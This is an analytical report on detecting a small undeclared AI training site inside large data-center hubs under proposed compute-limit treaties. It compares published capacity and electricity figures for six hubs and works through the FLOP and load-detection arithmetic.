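# Finding a small AI training site inside a large data-center hub

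## What is being looked for, and who would look

Developers train large AI models in data centers, buildings that house many computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Several proposed international agreements would cap the amount of computation in a training run or require owners of AI chips to register them. Someone would then have to find unregistered sites. A site that draws a few megawatts is much harder to spot than the largest ones, and it may be harder still to spot in a data-center hub, a metropolitan area where many data centers cluster. Northern Virginia is the biggest hub in the world; others include Dallas, Phoenix, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Singapore. Operators choose hubs because long-distance fiber lines and internet exchanges meet there, and because customers want their machines close to everyone else's.

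### One building in electrical terms

A building's IT capacity is the maximum power it can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Its load is the electricity it draws at a given moment. A building with an IT capacity of 20 megawatts (MW), or 20 million watts, usually has a load well below that because some racks are empty and some machines are idle.

Suppose the computers draw 12 MW. Cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment take another 3.6 MW, so the utility's meter registers 15.6 MW. The power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total power divided by the power the computers draw, which here is 1.3. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the power went to computing.

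Energy is load added up over time. A building that averages 15.6 MW over the 8,760 hours of a year uses about 137,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). If its peak load that year was 18 MW, its load factor (average load divided by peak load) is 0.87. Machines that run all night raise the load factor, while an office block that empties at six has a much lower one.

These quantities are easy to confuse because property firms count IT capacity, while utilities count metered load or energy. A building with 20 MW of IT capacity could draw 26 MW from the grid when full, but it might never come close to that.

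Many buildings in hubs are colocation data centers, where tenants rent space and power from the owner and bring their own computers. One tenant might take 5 MW of a building's 20 MW. The utility may still bill only the owner, for the whole building. The owner knows roughly how much power each tenant uses but often can't see what the tenant's computers are doing.

### Who would search, and under what rules

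The verifier is the regulator, inspectorate or treaty body that would have to find undeclared sites. It is hypothetical for now, since no agreement of this kind is in force. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers want to halt work toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would measure each training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

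A separate rule in the same draft would require any linked set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to sit in a declared facility, whatever the chips are used for. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the field uses as a standard unit, so computing capacity is often given in H100-equivalents. Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

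Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies already know where the large AI data centers are. Under their proposed treaty, domestic authorities would use their legal powers to find smaller ones, for example through compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with construction technicians. Inspectors from the treaty's technical body would oversee this work. The United States and China would also verify independently, since neither would take the other's word. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) instead proposes a new agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency would agree computation limits with the member states, and AI hardware would report its usage directly to it.

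The proposals differ widely on where to set a threshold, and only four of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) name one. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁴, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban at 10²⁵. Aguirre proposes a ban at 10²⁷ and a license requirement from 10²⁵, and Miotti and colleagues propose the same two thresholds.

Two existing laws use the same unit for a milder purpose. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties. California's SB 53, which the state enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and obliges them to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Neither law forbids a run of any size,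 and both attach to the developer and the model. They send nobody out to look for a building. (Energy-reporting rules do apply to buildings in some hubs, but they have thresholds of their own, in units of power.)

Small sites matter to a verifier partly because a few megawatts are enough to break the stricter limits, as the arithmetic below shows. A small site may also be part of a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concluded that developers can spread one run over several linked sites.

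How well a search goes depends on the verifier's access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that a country can use alone, such as satellite imagery, from those that need the other side's permission, such as inspections. It puts energy monitoring in the first group, assuming that a foreign government could obtain grid data through espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten treat energy monitoring as dependent on the utility's cooperation. For a small site in a hub, the second view seems safer to plan around. A domestic regulator with legal powers can ask the utility about a particular customer, while an outsider may have only total electricity figures and photographs.

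### Three questions that need separate answers

A search in a hub has to establish whether there is a load, whether that load is a data center, and whether the data center is doing undeclared AI training. Confirming undeclared training would also settle the first two questions, but finding a load or a data center does not show that such training is happening. Most of the evidence a verifier can collect bears on only one of the three questions.

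Detecting the load is a job for electrical engineers. Six megawatts would usually come from a utility, which bills someone for it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare 6 MW to the consumption of about 5,500 American homes and judge it too small to help much in finding secret data centers. They would rather track the chips from the factory onward. Their judgment is sound for an outsider watching a whole grid, but less convincing for the utility. The utility is unlikely to overlook a customer of that size, though it might well not know what the customer does with the power.

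Identifying a known load as a data center takes different evidence. Data centers draw power evenly day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But Koopmanschap and Barten list several other users with the same flat pattern, including cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, refrigeration-heavy buildings and factories that run continuous processes. In a hub, a large flat load quite probably is a data center, but so are many of its neighbors, so the pattern does little to tell them apart.

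Undeclared training is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on both what the computers are doing and what the operator has declared. A data center may hold no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart, citing Goldman Sachs, put the non-AI share of data-center power above 80% in 2024, though the building boom since then has probably reduced it. Any AI chips present may be running a finished model for its users (inference) rather than training one. Even training may be lawful if the operator declared it.

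Writers on verification make similar distinctions. Wasil and colleagues separate unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates accounting for all the computing in known data centers from making sure there are no hidden data centers.

How much inspectors must prove depends on the rule. If every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be registered, finding an unregistered one is enough to prove a violation, whatever it was running. If the rule only limits FLOP, inspectors must reconstruct what the chips did over weeks or months, which they cannot do from the state of the building on the day of the visit.

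### The reference site

The reference site is an undeclared training site with 5 MW of IT capacity. It draws about 6 MW at the electricity meter, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2. It could be a small separate building or one hall in a larger colocation building.

Researchers are less sure that a data center can be detected when it is as small as this site. Scher and colleagues say data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They say it is unclear how easily one with 1,000 chips could be found, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten think facilities that nobody is deliberately hiding remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, and that detection gets sharply worse below that. They add that this threshold is based on a single piece of open research, so intelligence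 agencies may well do better.

5 MW can power about 3,850 H100 chips. NVIDIA rates its DGX H100 server, which holds eight H100s, at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or just under 1.3 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and fans. Scher and Thiergart use nearly the same ratio, about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s. The actual number could be lower because network switches and storage also need power, or higher because servers seldom run at their rated maximum.

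Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at around $500,000, so the reference site's chips would cost roughly $120 million. The owner is therefore a company, a government, or someone with similar resources. The site is also about 240 times larger than the smallest cluster that would have to be registered under their treaty. That cluster, 16 H100s, needs only about 21 kW, and searching for clusters of that size would be much harder.

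The H100's usable peak speed for ordinary training is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (FLOP per second) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. NVIDIA lists twice that speed, 1,979 teraFLOPS, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a set pattern. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, and NVIDIA notes on the chip's datasheet that the speed is half as high without it.

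No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. Utilization is the fraction of the peak that the run achieves. With 40% utilization and a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the sum is:

3,850 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

In 90 days, the reference site would perform about twelve times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues, which it would pass on its eighth day. Its 90-day total is slightly above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act and about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the site could perform in 23 days. The site could not have matched the largest developers. By Epoch AI's figures, xAI's Grok 4, at the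 time the largest training run on record, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about forty times the site's 90-day total.

Whether the reference site exceeds the EU mark depends on the utilization assumed. Epoch AI assumes 30% in its own calculation, which gives 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and keeps the site under the mark. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, which they call realistic but optimistic, and at that rate the site would exceed the mark with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The comparison with the 10²⁴ limit is much less sensitive to this assumption, because utilization would have to fall below 3.5% for the site to stay within that limit over 90 days.

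Some proposals would also regulate how fast a cluster can compute, regardless of how long it runs. The reference site peaks at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Miotti and colleagues would license clusters from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and ban them above 10¹⁹, while Aguirre would license them from 10¹⁸ and ban them above 10²⁰. The site would be legal under either proposal if it had a license.

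### The same five megawatts with newer chips

The H100 went on sale in 2022, and most buyers now order newer chips. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in more than half, according to Epoch AI sales data reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Nvidia has since put the next generation, Rubin, into full production.

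For a 100 MW site, NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined speed of 160 exaFLOPS (1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second) in 16-bit formats, without sparsity. The reference site, at a twentieth of that size, would have 2,000 chips and a speed of 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization over 90 days, it would perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the H100 figure with about half as many chips.

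The gain is larger in 8-bit formats, which trade some precision for speed. DeepSeek used them for much of V3's training. In these formats, NVIDIA gives 700 exaFLOPS for the 100 MW site, and the reference site's total comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just past the SB 53 threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would count 8-bit operations in full, because it uses either the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

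The table gives the time that the reference site would need to reach each mark, at 40% utilization throughout.

| Mark (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring line, Scher and colleagues | 1.8 hours | 52 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Ban, Scher and colleagues | 7.6 days | 3.6 days | 20 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; ban, Al Ramiah and colleagues | 76 days | 36 days | 8 days |
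| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 83 days |
| 10²⁷ | Ban, Aguirre; ban, Miotti and colleagues | 21 years | 10 years | 2.3 years |

The Rubin columns are rougher estimates than the H100 column. NVIDIA does not specify whether its 100 MW includes cooling. If it does, the 6 MW at the meter would support 2,400 chips, and every Rubin total would rise by a fifth. But the specification describes a very large site built to NVIDIA's own design, and a 5 MW hall might support fewer chips per megawatt.

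The B300 generation gives a similar result. Lenovo rates a rack of 72 such chips at 135 kW, with peaks up to 155 kW, so at 5 MW all the site's AI hardware would fit in 37 racks, or 32 if the operator allowed for every rack peaking at once. NVIDIA lists 360 petaFLOPS for the rack in 16-bit formats but does not specify whether the figure assumes sparsity. Thirty-seven racks would produce between 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and the lower figure is more likely because NVIDIA quoted the H100 with sparsity.

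Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the computing output of a 5 MW site doubles about every two years without using more electricity, and the power needed to reach a fixed compute limit keeps falling. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days takes about 420 kW of IT capacity with H100s, 200 kW with Rubin chips in 16-bit formats, and under 50 kW with Rubin chips in 8-bit formats.

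Better training methods also make the reference site more capable each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and they allow for lowering their thresholds. The site still falls further behind the largest developers, because frontier training runs grow about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

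With Rubin chips, the reference site amounts to about 8,100 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and about 17,700 by 8-bit speed. This moves it into the range that Scher and colleagues consider probably easy to find, even though its power load and cooling needs have not changed. Estimates of detectability in H100-equivalents hold for H100 hardware, but for newer chips it is safer to convert them back into megawatts.

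Newer chips also make it harder to infer computation from energy use. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could estimate a data center's FLOP from its measured energy use, though they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The reference site uses about 13,000 MWh in 90 days. Depending on the chip and the number format, that energy corresponds to between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range that includes the California threshold. The uncertainty hardly matters for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because even the lowest estimate is twelve times that limit, provided that the chips are being used for training.

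## Reading the published capacity figures for six hubs

A verifier in a hub would probably start from the hub's total capacity, since it is published by property firms that advise data-center landlords, tenants and investors. These firms call a market's total capacity its inventory and give it in megawatts. Dividing the reference site's 5 MW by the inventory gives the site's share of the hub, but this share is easy to misread.

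CBRE, a property-services company, publishes capacity figures for all six hubs. Its *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) covers the three American hubs in mid-2026, and its *Global Data Center Supply Can't Keep Up with Demand* (2026) covers Frankfurt, Singapore and Amsterdam in the first quarter of 2026.

The *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* from Knight Frank, another property firm, gives each market's 2025 figure and forecasts for 2026 and 2027. Knight Frank expects 3.5 GW to open in Ashburn, its name for the Northern Virginia market, during 2026 and 2027. That is roughly the difference between its 2025 and 2027 figures, so the 2026 figure is best read as a forecast for the end of the year.

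A third firm, JLL, publishes its counts in separate publications. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) puts Northern Virginia at nearly 7 GW in mid-2026. *North America Data Center Report* (Batson, 2026) gives counts for Dallas and Phoenix at the end of 2025, and *KI-Boom verändert europäische Rechenzentrumslandschaft* (Weber and Williams, 2026) gives them for Frankfurt and Amsterdam in mid-2026.

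| Hub | CBRE inventory, 2026 (MW) | Reference site's share of CBRE inventory | Knight Frank, 2025 (MW) | Knight Frank, 2026 forecast (MW) | JLL (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 4,496.5 (mid-year) | 0.11% | 5,389 | 7,117 | nearly 7,000 (mid-2026) |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 1,432.8 (mid-year) | 0.35% | 1,528 | 1,952 | 2,423 (end of 2025) |
| Frankfurt | 1,222.5 (first quarter) | 0.41% | 868 | 1,035 | 970 (mid-2026) |
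| Phoenix | 1,069.2 (mid-year) | 0.47% | 1,793 | 2,249 | 1,653 (end of 2025) |
| Singapore | 821.0 (first quarter) | 0.61% | 1,110 | 1,126 | – |
| Amsterdam | 634.0 (first quarter) | 0.79% | 582 | 670 | 611 (mid-2026) |

By CBRE's count, only Northern Virginia is a multi-gigawatt hub. Dallas, Frankfurt and Phoenix have between 1 and 1.5 GW each, and Singapore and Amsterdam each have less than 1 GW. The reference site would be about 1/900 of the inventory in Northern Virginia and 1/127 of the inventory in Amsterdam.

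The other firms would put more hubs in the multi-gigawatt class. Knight Frank expects Phoenix to pass 2 GW in 2026, and JLL put Dallas above 2 GW at the end of 2025. Steele reports that Dallas then added over 2 GW in the first half of 2026. If JLL kept the same boundaries, its Dallas total is now around 4.4 GW, three times CBRE's.

Cushman & Wakefield, a fourth firm, is harder to compare because its public summaries mostly give totals for whole regions, but it does have a figure for Singapore. Its *Asia Pacific Data Centre H1 2024 Update* (2024) lists 985 MW in operation, and Caillavet (2025), in *APAC Data Centre Pipeline Grew 16% in H1 on AI-Driven Demand*, gives the firm's figure a year later as 1 GW. Singapore's digital development ministry, MDDI (2026), gave a higher figure than any of the firms, telling parliament in February that the country has more than 1.4 GW of capacity in more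 than 70 cloud, enterprise and colocation data centers. Published totals for Singapore therefore range from 821 MW to more than 1.4 GW.

### Why the counts differ

The biggest difference is usually whether a firm counts buildings that companies own and use themselves. CBRE's *Global Data Center Trends 2026* (2026) calls its Northern Virginia figure "wholesale" inventory, meaning capacity that landlords lease in large blocks. Such a count would exclude a data center that Amazon or Google builds for its own machines. Knight Frank includes these buildings, along with ones that a developer builds for a single customer.

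The mid-2025 edition of JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) counted only colocation capacity, with 1,539 MW in Dallas and 865 MW in Phoenix. The next edition added buildings owned by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Within six months, the figures rose to 2,423 MW for Dallas and 1,653 MW for Phoenix, partly because of new construction but largely, it seems, because of the new definition. Batson warns that market sizes will look larger for this reason.

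Across North America, Batson finds 19 GW of leased capacity and 20 GW that hyperscalers own, so a count of leased space alone would miss about half. The hyperscaler-owned share varies widely between markets. In Columbus, Ohio, hyperscalers own 2,622 MW of the 3,541 MW total.

This distinction determines whether the inventory includes the reference site. If the site is one hall of a colocation building, the property firm counts its 5 MW as part of the landlord's leased capacity. If it is a separate building that its owner occupies, it may not be in any published total. Cushman & Wakefield, for example, excludes "captive" facilities, which are data centers that a company runs for its own use. The percentages in the table compare the site's capacity with the inventory, but do not imply that the inventory includes the site.

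Firms also define market boundaries differently. Batson lists Southern Virginia as a separate market with 2,000 MW, while Cushman & Wakefield's *Americas Data Center Update* (2026) treats Virginia as one market. CBRE reports that developers are looking at land along Interstate 95 toward Richmond, so the boundary between northern and southern Virginia may become harder to draw.

Frankfurt has spread in the same way. Cushman & Wakefield (2025) describe a region that includes Offenbach, Mainz, Darmstadt, Hattersheim and Hanau, and CBRE reports new projects up to 40 kilometers from the city. A circle of that radius covers about 5,000 square kilometers.

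In the Frankfurt row, Knight Frank's total is smaller than CBRE's, even in the forecast for the end of 2026, although Knight Frank counts company-owned buildings and CBRE apparently does not. JLL's total is smaller still. CBRE may be using a wider boundary or counting partly finished buildings more generously, but the totals alone are not enough to tell.

Singapore has a fixed border, but Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, also has a large data-center market. Knight Frank expects Johor to reach 1,152 MW in 2026, slightly more than Singapore. A treaty body might reasonably treat the two as one hub, but Singapore's own regulator could use its legal powers only in Singapore.

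A third difference is whether the total includes data centers that are not yet built. Polifke (2025), in *EMEA data centre market to exceed 24 GW in the foreseeable future*, gives 2.2 GW for the Frankfurt region on behalf of Cushman & Wakefield. That is more than twice JLL's 970 MW, but it combines data centers in operation, under construction and planned. Weber and Williams list 311 MW under construction and 687 MW planned separately from the 970 MW. Together the three figures come to almost 2 GW, so the two firms' totals are much closer than they first appear. Taking 2.2 GW as Frankfurt's operating capacity would put the reference site's share at 0.23% instead of 0.41%.

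The same misreading is possible for whole regions. *Cushman & Wakefield's H1 2026 EMEA Data Centre Market Update (2026)* reports 12.1 GW in operation across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and another 18.3 GW under construction or planned. For Virginia, two published figures are nearly the same but count different things. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Vacancy Falls to 3% in the Americas* gives about 13 GW of "overall stock", which combines operating, unfinished and planned capacity. Steele also gives 13 GW for Virginia, in 2026, but excludes projects still only planned.

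Some totals may be in IT capacity and others in total power. Knight Frank labels its figures as IT capacity. Weber and Williams write only of "installed" power, and MDDI does not specify which it means. In 2024, *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third*, an article on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), called the same 1.4 GW "computing capacity". This suggests IT capacity, but a loose phrase in a news article is weak evidence.

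Simple arithmetic can't explain the difference between Singapore's two capacity figures either. If 1.4 GW is total power, a PUE of about 1.4 would account for the whole difference from Cushman & Wakefield's 985 MW. But the firm counted 51 data centers, averaging 19 MW, and the government counts more than 70. Twenty more data centers of average size would add 380 MW and close nearly all of the gap, even if neither figure includes cooling. The difference could also come from a combination of the two.

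Whether the official 1.4 GW figure means IT capacity or total power makes a small difference for the reference site. The site's share is 0.36% if the figure is IT capacity. If it is total power, the share is 0.43%, calculated from the site's 6 MW at the meter.

### The gap in Northern Virginia

CBRE counted 4,182 MW in Northern Virginia in the first quarter of 2026, while Knight Frank's figure for the year is 7,117 MW. The difference, 2,935 MW, equals the capacity of 587 reference sites and is more than CBRE's inventory for Dallas and Frankfurt combined.

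Some of that gap exists because Knight Frank was forecasting capacity at the end of the year. If the capacity it expects opened at a steady pace, its count for the end of March would be about 5.8 GW, and the gap would be 1.6 GW, or around 330 reference sites.

JLL's figure of nearly 7 GW and CBRE's 4,496.5 MW both describe the middle of 2026, so comparing them doesn't require that adjustment. They differ by about 2.5 GW, the capacity of about 500 reference sites.

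Company-owned buildings account for part of the difference, but probably not all. JLL reported 5,574 MW in Northern Virginia in mid-2025, when it was counting only colocation, and CBRE's total was still well below that nine months later. One possible reason is that CBRE doesn't treat shell buildings as wholesale data centers. In a shell building, the landlord supplies the building and the tenant installs the electrical and cooling equipment. JLL classed 240 MW of the 647 MW that tenants took up in Northern Virginia in the first half of 2025 as shell.

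The firms' figures differ even when they count the same kinds of building. Knight Frank and JLL both include company-owned capacity, but for the end of 2025 Knight Frank gives 5,389 MW and JLL gives 6,315 MW. The 926 MW difference is enough for 185 reference sites.

The gigawatts of difference between firms' figures for Northern Virginia are mostly ordinary data centers that one firm includes and another leaves out, not hidden ones. A verifier who obtained both firms' lists of buildings could match them by address and would probably explain most of the difference. The totals are much less useful, because subtracting one from another leaves an error hundreds of times larger than the training site.

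The firms' figures agree most closely for Amsterdam, where CBRE reports 634 MW and JLL reports 611 MW. The method fails even there, because the 23 MW difference exceeds the combined capacity of four reference sites.

### What the site's share can and cannot tell a verifier

The reference site's share is seven times larger in Amsterdam than in Northern Virginia, but the share measures only relative size. The chance of detection depends on which records the verifier can see and how many other buildings look similar in them, so the site is not necessarily seven times easier to find in Amsterdam.

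The site would appear in the utility's customer accounts either as a 6 MW customer or as part of a landlord's bill, and the hub's total capacity would not affect which. If the verifier has to visit buildings instead, the number of buildings matters more than the hub's capacity.

Cushman & Wakefield's 2024 figures show 1,054 MW of capacity in Tokyo and 985 MW in Singapore, so the reference site would have been about 0.5% of either market. But Tokyo's capacity was spread over 115 data centers and Singapore's over 51, so an inspectorate visiting every one would have needed more than twice as many visits in Tokyo. A 5 MW building would also have looked more ordinary in Tokyo, where the average data center was 9 MW, than in Singapore, where it was 19 MW.

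The site's share also changes as the hub's capacity changes, even if the site stays the same. According to CBRE, Northern Virginia had about 3,050 MW in the first quarter of 2025, and the reference site would have been 0.16% of that. By mid-2026 it would have been 0.11%. This would have made the site harder to find in a search that relied on the hub's total, but not necessarily in a search of customer accounts.

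Using a different firm's figures can reverse the order of the hubs. By CBRE's count, the site is 0.47% of Phoenix's capacity and 0.41% of Frankfurt's. By Knight Frank's forecast for 2026, it is 0.22% of Phoenix's and 0.48% of Frankfurt's. A verifier who used such percentages to decide where to send inspectors first would be relying heavily on how a property firm defines its market.

The share shows roughly how accurate a hub-wide total would have to be for a missing or extra 5 MW to show up in it. In Northern Virginia, the total would have to be accurate to about one part in a thousand, but the firms' figures differ by more than a third.

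### Mixed dates, future contracts and unused capacity

Inventories grow fast enough that an analyst who compared a spring inventory with a summer list of known buildings might mistake ordinary growth for undeclared capacity. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, CBRE's count rose by 314.5 MW in Northern Virginia and 183.4 MW in Dallas, equivalent to 63 and 37 reference sites.

The CBRE column in the table mixes dates in this way, since its figures for Frankfurt, Singapore and Amsterdam are a quarter older than those for the American hubs. The effect on the shares is small. If Frankfurt kept growing at the 23% a year that CBRE reports, it would have had about 1,290 MW by mid-2026, and the site's share would have fallen from 0.41% to 0.39%.

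Official figures can be out of date even when they were recently repeated. Singapore's government was already citing a capacity of 1.4 GW in 2024 and still said in February 2026 that capacity "exceeds 1.4 gigawatts", although CBRE's count for the country grew by 11% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Published figures can also contain simple errors. CBRE has given the total for the eight main North American markets as "10.9 megawatts", but its full report gives 10,903 megawatts.

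Figures for future capacity cause larger errors, and the worst errors come from utilities' contract figures. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves most of the Northern Virginia hub, had about 47 GW of "contracted" data-center capacity in October 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). That total combines three stages of commitment. The customer first signs a letter authorizing engineering work on a substation, then one authorizing construction, and finally an electricity supply agreement.

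Most of the total is at the early contract stages. On its May 2026 earnings call, Dominion reported more than 50 GW in all, of which about 10.4 GW was under supply agreements (MarketBeat, 2026). Even a signed supply agreement does not mean that the machines are running. *Data Center Forecasting*, a slide deck that uses the same contract stages, charts the demand from signed contracts year by year to 2046.

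Fifty gigawatts is eleven times CBRE's inventory for Northern Virginia, although Dominion's territory extends well beyond the hub. Using that figure as the hub's size would shrink the reference site's share to 0.01%. Singapore's pipeline is smaller but could be misread in the same way. In August, EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026) announced a provisional allocation of 200 MW to four operators. None of the 200 MW should count as running capacity until the operators have built it.

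Adding future capacity can also make two sources seem to agree. CBRE lists 2,420.2 MW under construction in Northern Virginia in mid-2026. Adding that to its existing inventory gives 6,917 MW, close to JLL's "nearly 7 GW". But JLL's figure is for data centers that already exist, so the two firms' figures for existing capacity differ by about 2.5 GW. An analyst who matched the two totals would wrongly attribute that difference to construction sites.

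The last common error is to treat capacity as load. Landlords have begun to charge tenants for power they reserve but do not use. CBRE reports that more American leases now require tenants to pay for a minimum of between 60% and 85% of their reserved power. A tenant that reserves 5 MW with a 60% minimum would pay for 3 MW even in a month when its computers drew only 2 MW.

Utility planners make the same distinction. *Data Center Forecasting* notes "a big difference between capacity requests and demand". The slides list 3,514 MW of billed data-center demand in 2024 and 30,132 MW under engineering letters in July 2025.

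A verifier who expected the whole inventory to be in use would therefore predict far too much electricity use. If tenants in Northern Virginia used 70% of their capacity on average, about 1,350 MW of CBRE's inventory would be idle. That is the capacity of 270 reference sites, and a small change in the assumed percentage would change that number by dozens.

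## Testing a small load against the hub's total electricity use

A verifier with access to a utility's measured totals could look for a sudden rise of 6 MW, the reference site's load. This would take little work, because it requires only one series of numbers and no list of buildings. But it works only if the verifier can distinguish a 6 MW rise from other changes in the total.

### Measured load in the six hubs

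Northern Virginia has the most detailed figures. Dominion Energy has collected meter data on its data-center customers since 2013. Blackwell (2026), who directs the company's data-center practice, puts their 2025 coincident peak, which is their combined load when the whole system's load is highest, at 4 GW. The sum of customers' individual maximums is larger because they peak at different times. Dominion's forecast of billing demand for 2025, which is closer to that sum, was 4.2 GW. The choice of definition alone changes the total by about 200 MW, the load of 33 reference sites.

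*Data Center Forecasting* gives a load factor of about 90%, so the average load would be around 3.6 GW. Growth may explain part of the 10% gap between average and peak load, since a load that rises all year averages less than its year-end peak even if it stays constant within each day.

Dominion's system reached 24,678 MW on January 23, 2025, then its all-time peak, according to *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026). The 4 GW is about a sixth of that. JoJack also reports that Virginia's 451 data centers used 3,583 MW in 2024, an average of about 8 MW each, so a 6 MW load would not be unusual.

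The hub is as hard to define for load as for capacity. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes slides from Dominion that give maximum loads of 4,247.6 MW for the data centers in Loudoun County and 2,186.2 MW for those in Prince William County. These add up to 6.4 GW, far above Blackwell's figure. The two maximums may not have occurred at the same time, and some of the difference is a year's growth. The rest is probably data centers that buy their power from electric cooperatives, which share Dominion's transmission zone but have their own customers.

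Even a single company's figures can differ by more than the reference site's load. *Data Center Forecasting* charts billing demand for 2024 twice, once as 3,584 MW and once as 3,514 MW. The 70 MW difference may be only a typing error, but it is almost twelve times the reference site's load.

For Amsterdam, the best official figure covers the whole country. Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity* gives 5,100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for 2024, an average load of about 580 MW. The reference site would use 53 GWh a year, or 1% of that. Rounding to the nearest hundred can change the total by up to 50 GWh, nearly the site's annual consumption, and the national total rose by about 600 GWh in 2024. The figure also covers only grid connections used mainly for data centers. If the network operator's records classified the site as something else, its electricity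 would probably be missing from the total.

Amsterdam's share of the 580 MW is uncertain. Gemeente Amsterdam (2026), the city government, says about 71% of Dutch data centers are in the Amsterdam region and warns that good data on the industry are hard to find. Applying that percentage to electricity would give about 410 MW, which is probably too high because some of the largest users are elsewhere. One Microsoft site near Middenmeer, well to the north, used 1,170 GWh in 2025, according to DutchReview's *1% of the Netherlands’ electricity is used up by Microsoft’s data centre*.

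The city's total load is better known. Gemeente Amsterdam & Liander's *Themastudie Elektriciteit Amsterdam 3.0* (2024), a joint study with the local grid operator, gives a peak of 877 megavolt-amperes (MVA) in 2019 and 1,180 MVA in 2023. An MVA is roughly a megawatt for this purpose, so the reference site would be 0.5% of the 2023 peak, which also includes homes, offices, trams and the port.

In Dallas and Singapore, the most accessible electricity totals mix data centers with other users. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, publishes hourly load by weather zone, and Singapore's Energy Market Authority publishes half-hourly demand for the whole country. Two utilities serve metropolitan Phoenix, so a hub total would have to combine their data. Frankfurt's hub covers several towns, so a verifier would need figures from each network operator. For these four hubs, growth in capacity can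 be a rough guide to growth in load.

### When a step stands out from the noise

Suppose the site starts up all at once and raises the hub's total load by S megawatts. Forecasters can explain most of the total's ordinary variation from the weather, the hour and the day of the week. Their forecasts typically miss by about σ, the standard deviation of the forecast errors. A single reading reveals the increase only if S is several times σ.

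Averaging helps, because random errors partly cancel. If an analyst compares the average of n readings before the step with the average of n readings after it, the ratio of signal to noise is:

z = S ÷ (σ × √(2/n))

The 2 appears because both averages contain errors. Four times as many readings double the ratio. A common bar is z = 3, which random variation alone would exceed about once in 740 tests. The number of readings needed on each side is then:

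n = 2 × (3σ ÷ S)²

With exactly that many readings, a real step would exceed the detection threshold only half the time, because the remaining error is as likely to make the step look smaller as larger.

The result depends heavily on σ. Raw load varies widely from day to day. Dominion's daily peak rose by 970 MW, from 24,198 MW on Sunday, February 8, 2026 to 25,168 MW the next day, even though Monday was three degrees warmer. A forecaster would expect much of that rise because Monday was a working day, so that part would not count toward σ.

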